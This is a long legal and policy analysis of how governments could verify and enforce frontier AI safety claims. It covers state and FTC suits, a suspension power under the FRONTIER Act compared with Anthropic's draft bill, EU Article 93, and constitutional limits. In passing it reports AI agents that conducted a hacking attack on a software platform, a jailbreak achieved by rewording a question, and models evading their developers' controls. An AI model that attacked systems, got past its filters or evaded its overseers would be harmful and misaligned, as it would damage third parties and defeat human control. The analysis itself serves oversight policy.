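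Florida then went further than California when Attorney General James Uthmeier sought a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight, among other requirements, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. If a judge granted the injunction, Florida would have a form of compulsory verification that no legislature had enacted.

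The request will be hard to win. A judge considering a temporary injunction normally asks whether the state is likely to succeed at trial and whether waiting would cause harm that money cannot repair. The order should also address the specific wrong the state alleges. Evidence that a chatbot gave teenagers dangerous advice might justify age checks, but it is a poor reason to put an auditor in a research laboratory. The July attack is a much better reason, as long as Florida makes it part of the case.

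An order requiring AI oversight would also need to be specific. In 2018 a federal appeals court struck down a Federal Trade Commission order that required LabMD, a medical laboratory, to have a reasonable data security program, because the order was too vague to enforce. An order to have "adequate" AI oversight could fail for the same reason. The order should instead specify who chooses the overseer, which systems the overseer can inspect, and what happens after a bad finding.

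A court can order outside oversight and still get the kind of company-paid auditor whose weaknesses the Gujarat trial exposed. The 2012 privacy order required Facebook to hire an outside assessor every two years. The assessor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were operating effectively in the two years to February 2017. During that period, Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on its users, which later grew into a scandal affecting up to 87 million people.

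### A private suit against five developers

On November 12, 2026, four days before Bonta sued, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other organisations filed their own case under section 17200 against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), with Irreplaceable Education Fund as lead plaintiff, seeks an injunction but not money.

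Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the companies' own public statements about risk. The complaint quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes very badly, and similar warnings from Sam Altman and Elon Musk. The plaintiffs accept these warnings as true and argue that the companies carried on regardless, which is nearly the reverse of a false-claims case. The complaint may lead executives to give fewer interviews about these risks.

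Unlike Bonta, the four groups must also show that they lost money or property because of the practice, as private plaintiffs under this law have had to do since 2004. The California Supreme Court made this easier in 2023, when it held that an organisation can qualify if it diverted staff time to respond to a practice that threatened its mission. But OpenAI and the others will probably argue that campaigning about AI is part of these groups' normal work.

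### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the national ban on unfair and deceptive practices. On September 30, 2026, an official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating the AI industry. Such investigations can take years (Detrow and Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*).

Under a policy statement the commission adopted in 1983, a practice is deceptive if

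1. there is a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers,
2. the consumers are acting reasonably in the circumstances, and
3. the representation is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or do.

The FTC also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, which could be very useful for challenging safety claims. For example, Anthropic has stated that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. A state suing over that statement would look for a jailbreak the company knew about. The FTC could instead ask what testing supported the impression the statement gives. If readers would take it to mean that skilled people had searched hard, but the company had spent only an afternoon searching, the claim would be deceptive even if no jailbreak existed.

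The closest precedent on safety is the FTC's case against Evolv, which sells AI-powered weapons scanners to schools and stadiums. In November 2024 the FTC accused Evolv of overstating how well its scanners could detect weapons and ignore harmless objects. In one school, a scanner had missed a seven-inch knife that was then used in a stabbing. Evolv settled without paying a fine. It agreed not to make unsupported claims about its scanners and to let certain school customers cancel their contracts.

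Evolv supports the idea that a safety claim about AI can be deceptive, but it was an easy case. The schools bought the scanners for safety, so the claim clearly mattered to them, and anyone with a scanner could test it by carrying a knife through. A claim about whether a model helps with biological weapons is harder to check, and it is less clear that such a claim matters to the model's customers. The case also ended in a settlement, so no court tested the theory.

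The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) generally cannot seek a civil penalty for a first deceptive statement unless the company has broken an existing order or a specific rule, or had formal notice that the commission had already found the practice unlawful. It could fine Facebook in 2019 because the company was already under a 2012 order. The commission used to recover consumers' losses by going directly to a federal court, but the Supreme Court ended this in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* in 2021. It can still seek refunds through a slower route if the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

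A first FTC case against an AI developer would be valuable mainly for the order it produced, because each violation of an order can bring a penalty of about $53,000, and the commission can count many violations. But the threat of penalties depends on who runs the commission. In December 2025, it cancelled a year-old order against Rytr, an AI writing service, as part of the Trump administration's effort to remove obstacles to AI.

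### Investors and government customers

Investors who buy shares because of a false safety claim can sue under the main federal rule against securities fraud. They must show that the company knowingly or recklessly misled them about something material. Massey Energy, a coal company, advertised its commitment to safety and published favourable injury rates before an explosion killed 29 miners in 2010. A judge let its shareholders' fraud suit proceed, and they settled for $265 million.

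The rules become stricter when a company sells shares to the public. It is liable for a material falsehood in its registration statement even if it believed the claim was true. The banks selling the shares can escape liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, which gives them a reason to check safety claims beforehand. Anthropic filed an amended registration statement on November 10, 2026, and OpenAI has also been preparing to list its shares. According to The Next Web (2026), OpenAI will probably have to disclose the investigation that a coalition of state attorneys general had opened by June. But securities law protects investors, and a danger mainly to other people may not affect the share price much.

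Under the False Claims Act, a developer that knowingly or recklessly misrepresented a model's safety to win a federal contract could owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim for payment. Employees can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money. In 2022 the rocket maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle a suit by a former cybersecurity manager, who alleged that the company had misrepresented its compliance with security rules. The manager received $2.61 million. Rewards of this size give employees a strong incentive to come forward, including the network engineer whom SB 53's whistleblower section may not cover. The main obstacle is showing that the falsehood mattered to the government's decision to pay. If officials learn the truth and keep using the model, the company will argue that the falsehood didn't matter.

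### Suing afterwards and checking beforehand

An attorney general can demand records before filing a suit. Alabama opened an investigation of OpenAI in August 2026 under its deceptive-practices law, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The attorney general's subpoena seeks all potentially relevant documents, data and information. For any meeting it asks OpenAI to identify, the company must give the date, the place and everyone who attended. The responses could show whether a safety team warned executives, which testing the model could not. Fifteen states have also demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the attack, a sensible step because companies routinely delete old logs.

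But subpoenas arrive late. Bonta served his on September 30, 11 weeks after the attack, and the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) shows he was still asking questions about incidents and risks. According to the complaint, OpenAI had responded to his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed his office several times. Some redactions may be legitimate, since details of a security flaw can help attackers.

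METR's investigators, who had no legal powers, received far more information within weeks of the attack. If the state's account is right, OpenAI gave more to outside investigators whose questions it could limit than to an official who could sue over the answers. This is rational for a company, but it is a serious weakness of relying on lawsuits alone.

The lawsuit gives Bonta stronger tools, because a judge can punish the company if it withholds evidence. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor quoted by Detrow and Myrow, thinks the suit could produce a fuller account of what happened. But the suit could take years, and a settlement might keep much of the evidence private.

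In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell explained that lawsuits work well when companies understand the risks better than officials do, because the threat of paying damages encourages companies to use that knowledge. They work badly when a company could not pay for the harm or would probably escape being sued. OpenAI can easily pay for an incident the size of the Hugging Face attack. But as Irreplaceable Education Fund notes, Anthropic acknowledges in its registration statement that the entire insurance industry may be unable to underwrite the risk of a catastrophe. A lawsuit after such an event would come too late to protect or compensate most victims.

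Earlier checks would also make later lawsuits easier to win. If an independent auditor had inspected OpenAI's test network in the spring and kept a dated record of its internet connections, Bonta could much more easily prove what was true when the company made its assurances. The same record would help OpenAI if the network had been closed at the time.

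## Orders to suspend a model

A lawsuit over a false safety claim can take years, and the company can usually keep selling the model in the meantime. A suspension order stops the dangerous activity before most of the dispute is resolved. By the end of November 2026, Congress had not passed a law giving any official the power to suspend an AI model. The FRONTIER Act and a draft bill from Anthropic would both create this power, but the FRONTIER Act would let a cabinet member act alone, while Anthropic's draft would require a judge's approval.

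### An order from the Secretary of Commerce

Under section 8 of the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary determination and take effect as soon as the company receives it. The company would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too immediate to allow that.

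A provisional order would last at most 45 days, and the Secretary could not issue a second one on the same facts. To keep the model suspended for longer, the Secretary would have to make a written finding and issue a final order, which would last 90 days. Each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at that time.

An order can be narrower than a full shutdown. It could stop a model from answering questions about pathogens, cut off one group of customers, or apply only while a particular filter is missing. The order must state the conditions for lifting it and describe any correction that would remove the danger.

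The company would have 10 days to ask for a hearing on a provisional order. The Secretary would then have 30 days to hold the hearing and decide, and would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. But the Secretary would pick the hearing officer, so the department would be judging its own decision.

The federal district court in Washington, D.C., could overturn a final order that was arbitrary or unlawful. It could not review a provisional order before a final order was issued, except on a claim that the law, or the Secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse, there would be no final order to review, so a company could have a model suspended for 45 days without a judge ever examining the evidence.

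### An order from a judge

Politico reported on Anthropic's draft bill on October 16, 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge of the same Washington court to halt a model. The judge could order this only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of damage above $1 billion, the same scale California uses to define catastrophic risk. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that Commerce could not shut down a model by itself, even if its officials had decided that the risk was imminent.

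Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary from early November, described the bill as an early, private draft. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, has said the company is open to discussing the burden of proof.

### One dangerous model under both designs

In this hypothetical case, a verifier concludes on day 0 that a released model gives real help with a biological weapon. The verifier got past the model's filter by rewording a question, and its biologists think the instructions would work and cannot find them published anywhere. It has no evidence that a customer has tried the same thing. The table assumes that the ordinary federal rules on emergency court orders would apply to Anthropic's draft.

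| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| Evidence needed for a first halt | Enough for a preliminary determination | Enough to persuade a judge that the risk is imminent |
| Commerce hears from the verifier | By day 3 | By day 3 |
| Earliest halt | The day Commerce hears | Perhaps a day or two later |
| A judge first examines the evidence | As late as day 48 or after, or never | Before the halt |
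| Ending a mistaken order | Secretary must answer a request within 14 days | Company asks the judge |

The difference in speed may be small. Under the ordinary rules, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side, if waiting would cause irreparable harm. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period. But Commerce's lawyers would first need sworn statements from the biologists, and a judge who wanted to hear the company's experts could take weeks.

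The judge may refuse to order the suspension. The company would argue that nobody is known to be planning an attack, so any harm is foreseeable but not imminent. The Commerce Department would want the company's logs to see whether suspicious customers had asked similar questions, but it might not get them in time.

The FRONTIER Act largely avoids this dispute. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk need only be a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Read literally, the definition requires the risk to exist now but does not require the attack to be near. The invented model would meet that test on day 0. A court might still give "imminent" its everyday meaning, though the definition favours the Secretary.

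Suppose the biologists made a mistake, and the company proves on day 6 that the instructions don't work. Under the FRONTIER Act, it could ask the Secretary to lift the order and would get an answer by day 20. If a judge had issued a restraining order without hearing the company, it could ask the judge to lift that order on two days' notice under the ordinary rules. Neither route would likely compensate the company for lost sales. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act doesn't provide for compensation, and the federal government, unlike a private plaintiff, doesn't have to post security against losses from a wrongful injunction.

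The verifier could also be liable for a false alarm. The FRONTIER Act protects licensed verifiers from claims over catastrophes that happen, but that protection does not seem to cover a developer's claim for sales lost to a mistaken warning. A verifier could therefore face less legal risk for missing a real danger than for reporting one that turned out to be false. A contract might limit the developer's claims, but Congress should extend the immunity to warnings given in good faith.

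### The European power to restrict a model

Since August 2, 2026, Article 93 of the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to request that a provider restrict a general-purpose model's availability on the European market, withdraw the model or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request.

The Commission has to show only that the measure is "necessary and appropriate", not that a catastrophe is imminent. Before making a request, it can open a structured dialogue with the provider and accept binding commitments instead. The article sets no deadline for ending a restriction, so a company that wanted one lifted quickly would have to negotiate or go to the EU's courts.

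This is better suited to a developer that keeps delaying repairs to a weak filter than to the hypothetical case, in which an attacker might use the model tonight. The Commission would first need to learn of the finding, but the American bills would send the verifier's report to Washington. A European restriction would also leave the model available elsewhere.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

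The United States has taken two models offline without a procedure designed for doing so. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a government letter ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's employees.

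Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities, so it disabled both models for every customer. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access on July 1, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* identifies the legal basis as the Export Control Reform Act, a 2018 law meant mainly to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the move unprecedented because Commerce was controlling the mere use of a model. It is doubtful that the law allows this, but Anthropic would have had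 trouble getting a quick ruling because Congress exempted most decisions under the act from the usual court review of federal agencies.

The evidence seems thin, though much of what is known about it comes from Anthropic. The company says officials described a narrow jailbreak that consisted of asking Fable to read some software and fix the flaws. It says the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* (Provos, 2026) traces the jailbreak to researchers at Amazon and adds that their findings included one demonstration of an actual exploit, which every model Anthropic tested could reproduce.

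Even the basic sequence of events is uncertain. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* reports that officials first demanded that Anthropic withdraw Fable, and that the company did not. If so, the government at least tried persuasion, but the post says it is unclear who made the demand or how precisely they explained their concern.

The episode shows that the government can act within hours without a special law. But the order was badly suited to the problem. If the concern was a weak filter, an American criminal could exploit it as easily as a foreign one, and a British hospital had done nothing to justify losing access. Anthropic's statement mentions no condition the company could meet to get the models back online.

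Under the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic would have been entitled to a written basis for the order and a list of conditions for ending it. Known, minor software flaws would be weak grounds for finding a risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But a provisional order could have lasted longer than the 19-day suspension, so Anthropic would probably not have reached a judge under that bill either.

Neither bill is certain to prevent another such use of export controls. Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official who gave a different reason, such as keeping technology away from foreigners, could argue that the rule did not apply. Anthropic's draft bars every other federal agency and officer from suspending a model, according to press accounts. But Cimino says the draft "doesn't replace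 the government's other national security authorities or export controls", and Commerce administers the export controls imposed on Anthropic.

### Does the government regularly prevent releases?

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for a federal law from the advocacy group ARI, says the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The part about unspecified criteria is well supported. The June letter gave no details of the security concern, and by August senators were also complaining about opaque, case-by-case restrictions.

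ARI's phrase "regularly preventing" is harder to support. The June order suspended models that Anthropic had already released. Earlier in 2026, the White House had asked Anthropic not to expand access to Mythos, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. That comes closer to preventing a release, but it was a request, and selected organisations already had the model. ARI also used the present tense, although it was writing after three states had passed frontier laws. That means July at the earliest, when Fable and Mythos were back online.

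The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues more carefully that the administration's steps since April together amount to a de facto licensing regime, though no single step creates one. It also says these steps starkly contradict the June 2 executive order, which stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. The contradiction is legally weaker than it looks, because Commerce relied on a separate law for its June 12 letter. But a developer who read the order on June 2 would have had no reason to expect that letter.

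Two public interventions don't establish a regular practice. There may have been more, because a company that complies after a phone call has little reason to announce it. The evidence would have better supported a claim by ARI that the administration intervenes without published criteria and that outsiders can't tell how often.

### Whether "imminent" comes too late

Fathom objects that officials need tools before a catastrophe is imminent. This objection is stronger against Anthropic's draft than against the FRONTIER Act, which defines "imminent" very loosely. But even a broad emergency power is poorly suited to ordinary repairs. An official who finds a mediocre filter may hesitate to declare an emergency, and the company may wait to see whether she does. Representative Trahan's November revision includes a power to order corrections, which would fill this gap if it came with a deadline.

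ARI would put the conditions for stopping into each company's safety framework. If officials and the company disagreed about whether a protection was adequate, development or deployment would stop until they resolved the dispute. This rule would take effect early, but it would also let an official stop a release just by refusing to accept a protection as adequate, so it would need a time limit.

Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the model should be taken down first and the arguments heard afterward. Cimino had compared Anthropic's plan to existing rules on urgent workplace and chemical dangers, under which officials go to a judge. Mowshowitz replies that those are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with a frontier model may be impossible to undo. He also objects that the thresholds are too high, because the attack on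 Hugging Face killed nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage. That objection is fair for rules that apply only after harm occurs, but less convincing against the halt clause, which depends on what a model could do next.

Others worry that a president will use the power against a company he dislikes. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, considers the shutdown power in Anthropic's draft bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act's, and says even someone who takes safety seriously might prefer this if they did not trust the executive branch. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a weak power, since it was the company the government suspended. It also has some reason for its distrust, because the Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February, before the June letter. Without published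 reasons, outsiders cannot rule out that the letter was retaliation, though the ban does not prove that it was.

The FRONTIER Act's protections against such abuse are weaker than they first appear. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment before making a finding only if the department has published methods for one, so a Secretary could avoid the requirement by never publishing any. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but can ignore her advice. Congress would get a copy of every order within three days, while the public would see only the final ones.

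The amount of evidence an order should require depends on how much the order stops. Suppose the invented model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of an attack that kills 100,000 people. Each day of delay would then cause 10 deaths on average, a loss of about $130 million at $13 million per life. If a full shutdown ended all sales at a company with $40 billion in yearly revenue, the company would lose about $110 million a day, so the shutdown would barely be worth it even if the verifier was certainly right. Blocking only questions about pathogens might cost 1% of sales, or $1.1 million a day, which would be worth it even if the verifier had only a 2% chance of being right. A law could therefore let officials impose narrow restrictions on modest evidence but require much more for a full shutdown.

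ARI's design for emergency orders balances speed against the risk of abuse better than either bill does. An order would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did, the order would stay in force during an expedited review, but would lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period. The court could uphold the order only on substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Under this rule, the government would have had to defend its June letter to a judge by the following Monday or let the order lapse.

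Three days is a short time to prepare a case about biology, but officials would only have to file by then, not prove everything. No court procedure would help against private threats, however. For example, the White House's request about Mythos left nothing for a judge to review.

### Published weights and internal models

A suspension works best when a model runs only on its developer's computers and customers reach it over the internet, because the developer can then switch it off for everyone. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that would require companies that operate models to be able to shut them down and cut off dangerous accounts.

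If a developer has published a model's weights, anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model. A FRONTIER Act order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts together with them, but not someone unconnected to the developer who has downloaded the weights. It is unclear whether a website that hosts the weights and knows about the order would count as acting together with the developer. The order would normally extend to fine-tuned or compressed versions, which would stop the developer from making small changes and selling the model under a new name.

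Provos argues that such controls would bind law-abiding American companies while similar abilities spread through models with public weights. This is a good reason to expect a suspension to help only temporarily, but that can be worth having. CAISI put one of the strongest Chinese open models about eight months behind the American leaders. If a dangerous ability appears first in a closed model, eight months would give governments and companies time to repair software or improve screening of orders for genetic material.

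To suspend an open model, officials have to act before the developer releases its weights. The FRONTIER Act treats the release of weights as a change that can require a new transparency report. But according to the Office of Rep. Trahan, the developer may publish that report before or when it deploys the changed model. If the developer published the report and released the weights on the same day, the report would come too late to support a suspension.

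A company can easily switch off a model it uses only internally, but with no customers using the model, nobody outside would notice if the company kept it running. Both bills would allow orders to halt internal use, which Mowshowitz considers a big improvement in Anthropic's draft. To enforce such an order, a verifier would need to monitor the company's computing records.

Switching the model off also leaves its weights in storage, where someone could steal them. The FRONTIER Act counts storage as a possible source of catastrophic risk, but its orders can suspend or restrict only development, deployment and internal use. The Secretary could refuse to let the company use the model again until it improved its security, but may not have the power to order it to protect the stored weights in the meantime.

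The company may also have used the model to help build its successor. An order automatically covers models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, but only if the company develops them after receiving the order. If the successor is already finished, the Secretary would have to know that it exists and name it in the order.

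## Constitutional limits and the split between states and Washington

A developer that receives a penalty, a demand for documents or a suspension order can challenge the law behind it as well as the facts. American courts limit when a government can make a company speak, fine it without a jury, search its premises, reveal its trade secrets or put it under the power of a private body. These limits would not stop Congress or a state from requiring verification, but courts could use them to strike down some clauses in the current texts. Congress can also displace state laws with a federal law.

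### Whether a risk assessment is a fact or an opinion

The First Amendment generally protects a company's right to stay silent, but courts are more lenient when a state requires a seller to disclose facts to customers. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to disclose that. Under *Zauderer*, a state can compel disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about a service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome.

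Much of a transparency report should pass this test because it states facts, such as the model's release date and whether outsiders tested it. A statement about how likely the model is to help someone build a weapon is harder to classify because it combines test results with a judgement.

A developer would rely on two later cases. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that made pregnancy centres opposed to abortion post a notice about state-funded services, including abortion. The notice described services the centres did not provide, and abortion was a controversial subject. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled against parts of a state law that required large social media companies to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court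 held that this made the companies express opinions on controversial subjects in the state's terms.

*X Corp.* is the more worrying case for SB 53 because SB 53 also makes companies describe their policies using a definition the state wrote. But the social media law concerned which lawful speech a company should remove, while SB 53 concerns the dangers of the company's own product. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a case about children's online safety, the same court suggested that a duty to report some kinds of risk might be acceptable. It objected to California's requirement because the state wanted companies to assess the risk that children would see speech it disliked.

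A company that regards AI catastrophe as science fiction would still have a respectable argument, since experts disagree about whether a model could escape control and kill people. Legislators can reduce this legal risk by requiring fewer opinions. A law could require the company to state which tests it ran, what the results were and what it did next. These are facts even if the company thinks the tests were pointless, and a verifier can check a test score more easily than a claim that risk is "low".

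The FRONTIER Act raises a different problem because it makes the largest developers publish a verifier's report on their own websites. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. Public Utilities Commission* (1986), the Supreme Court held that California could not make a utility put a critic's newsletter in its billing envelopes. A verifier's report is more factual than a newsletter, but the government could avoid a dispute over compelled speech by publishing the report itself.

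Some applications of the state bans on false statements are also open to constitutional challenge. False advertising has no constitutional protection, but in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court struck down a ban on lying about military medals, and most of the justices agreed that falsehood alone does not remove protection. An executive who says in a televised debate that his models could never cause a disaster is taking part in a public argument, and a court might refuse to penalise him for a careless falsehood. The federal bill's narrower rule, which covers only knowing falsehoods in required reports, would be easier to defend.

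### Penalties and the right to a jury

The Seventh Amendment gives defendants the right to a jury in many federal civil cases. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose civil penalties for fraud in its own tribunal. The case belonged in the ordinary courts because the penalties were meant to punish, and the charge also closely resembled common-law fraud. A charge of publishing a false safety claim would resemble common-law fraud too.

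On June 4, 2026, the Court ruled 8–1 against phone companies in a related case. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had issued penalty orders against the companies over their handling of customers' location data, and they argued that the orders violated their right to a jury. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that nobody has to pay an FCC order until the Justice Department wins a jury trial, in which the commission's findings carry no weight. A company can instead pay and appeal to judges.

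Congress could copy this procedure for an AI regulator. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress could provide that unpaid orders carry no extra penalty or interest and that the agency cannot hold them against the company in other matters. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal, under which an agency would impose penalties, would need a design like this. The disadvantage is that the Justice Department may decline to sue even when the regulator has found a violation.

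The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids the Seventh Amendment problem, because the Attorney General has to go to court to collect a penalty. State attorneys general can also sue for most penalties, so the Justice Department could not block every case by declining to sue. The Seventh Amendment does not apply to state proceedings, so a state agency's fine would have to satisfy only any jury-trial right in that state's constitution.

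The bill's rules on emergency orders are harder to defend. Under the U.S. House text, a company that disobeyed a final order could not dispute the order's validity when the government sued for penalties. A jury would decide only whether the company had disobeyed, not whether the model was dangerous. This restriction is probably constitutional, since the company could have challenged the order in a separate case. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court allowed a similar arrangement for wartime price controls.

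A provisional order is more doubtful, because it can lapse without any court having reviewed it. A company that ignored the order might still owe $10 million a day, and a manager who did so wilfully could face up to 10 years in prison. In *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), an immigration case, the Supreme Court held that the government could not base a conviction on an administrative order if the defendants had been denied the chance to challenge it in court. Congress could fix this by letting the company argue, in any later penalty case or prosecution, that the evidence had not justified the order.

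### Private verifiers and the horse-racing cases

Congress can use private bodies to help carry out a law, but government officials have to stay in charge. Jenner & Block's *Racing on the Emergency Docket* quotes the usual test, under which a private body may aid a federal agency that "retains authority over the implementation of federal law". Courts disagree about how much authority the agency has to keep, and the main dispute is over the regulation of horse racing.

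In 2020 Congress let a private corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, write and enforce national rules for thoroughbred racing under Federal Trade Commission supervision. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held the law unconstitutional in 2022. Congress amended it, but in 2024 the court held that the enforcement provisions were still unconstitutional.

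In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court approved a telephone subsidy program that relied on a private administrator. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the Midwest, said the Court did so because the FCC kept the final decisions. The Supreme Court then told the lower courts to reconsider the racing cases, and they disagreed with each other again. In December 2025 the Sixth Circuit upheld the law because the Authority is "subordinate to" the trade commission, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025). The Fifth Circuit (2026) concluded on June 11 that *Consumers' Research* did not affect its earlier decision. A petition asking the Supreme Court to review the Sixth Circuit's case was pending at the end of June, according to a brief by the National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association (2026).

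The FRONTIER Act's IVOs should be safer from constitutional challenge than the racing authority. The Racing Biz's *Fifth Circuit strikes down HISA* reports that the court objected to the Authority's power to "investigate, issue subpoenas, conduct searches, levy fines, and seek injunctions", and noted that federal oversight came only after enforcement. An IVO can investigate, but it must leave fines and court orders to officials. The Under Secretary also approves its methods before it starts work.

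The standard of acceptable risk is a weaker point because it is so vague that an IVO's own methods would largely determine which companies pass. A hostile judge could say that a private firm was writing the rules. The company would also have to publish a bad finding within 30 days, whether or not an official agreed with it. Expressly empowering the Under Secretary to review findings and set them aside would help, as would Trahan's plan in the November revision to have federal officials, rather than IVOs, order corrections.

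A challenger may be able to choose a sympathetic court. The July text requires disputes about emergency orders to be heard in Washington, D.C., but has no similar rule for challenges to the IVO system. SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, has its headquarters in Texas and could sue there.

### Inspections without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment protects business records as well as homes. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to any police officer who asked. An owner who refused could be arrested on the spot. The Court held that owners must have a chance to object to a neutral decision-maker before having to comply. An exception covers closely regulated industries, but the Court said it had recognised only four: alcohol, guns, mining and car junkyards. AI development would be hard to add to that list because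 it has had very little regulation.

The Fourth Amendment may apply to an IVO even though an IVO is not a police officer. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the amendment to drug tests that private railways carried out under federal rules. The case for treating an IVO as an arm of the government would be stronger if officials assigned it to a developer than if the developer chose it. A reform that made IVOs more independent of developers could therefore make a Fourth Amendment claim easier to bring.

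Under the July text, a company that refused an IVO's request would get a hearing before it paid anything, because the Attorney General would have to sue. But penalties of up to $1 million a day could build up while it waited. If a judge took 60 days to decide whether the request was reasonable, the company would have risked up to $60 million by objecting, and a court might think this made the right to object worthless. Congress could pause the penalties whenever a company took a good-faith objection to a judge, and give the judge perhaps a week to rule. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill needs such a rule more urgently, since it sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day for refusing a request for a model's weights.

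### Trade secrets

A government that reveals a trade secret may have to pay for it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), Monsanto objected to the publication of safety data it had given federal officials to get its pesticides approved. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, so the government could owe compensation for disclosing data it had received under a promise of confidentiality. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted later, when the law made clear that officials might disclose it.

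A developer that hands over test results under a new AI law would likewise know the conditions in advance. But it could cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit that a farmer must give up property to receive. The Court distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about dangerous chemicals. Developers would therefore want a judge to see their models as ordinary goods like raisins, while the government would want them seen as dangerous products like pesticides.

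The dispute may never arise, because the current proposals rely on confidential access. Developers can redact what they publish, and the FRONTIER Act exempts IVO reports from federal public-records requests. The unredacted transparency reports that the Under Secretary would receive have no equally clear exemption, although the general exemption for trade secrets should cover much of them. The bill lets her decide whether a redaction in an IVO report is too broad, but it does not say what the company must do if she finds that it is. Even if she revealed a genuine secret, *Monsanto* suggests that the usual remedy would be compensation, which would leave the verification system in place.

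### What section 9 would displace

Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, and Congress can also forbid states to legislate on a subject. Lawyers call both preemption. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would forbid states to "adopt or enforce" laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the areas of catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of laws the clause targets.

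The table gives the probable effect of the July text.

| State rule | Probable effect |
|---|---|
| Duty to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports | Displaced |
| Duty to report critical safety incidents | Displaced |
| Annual outside audit in Illinois | Displaced |
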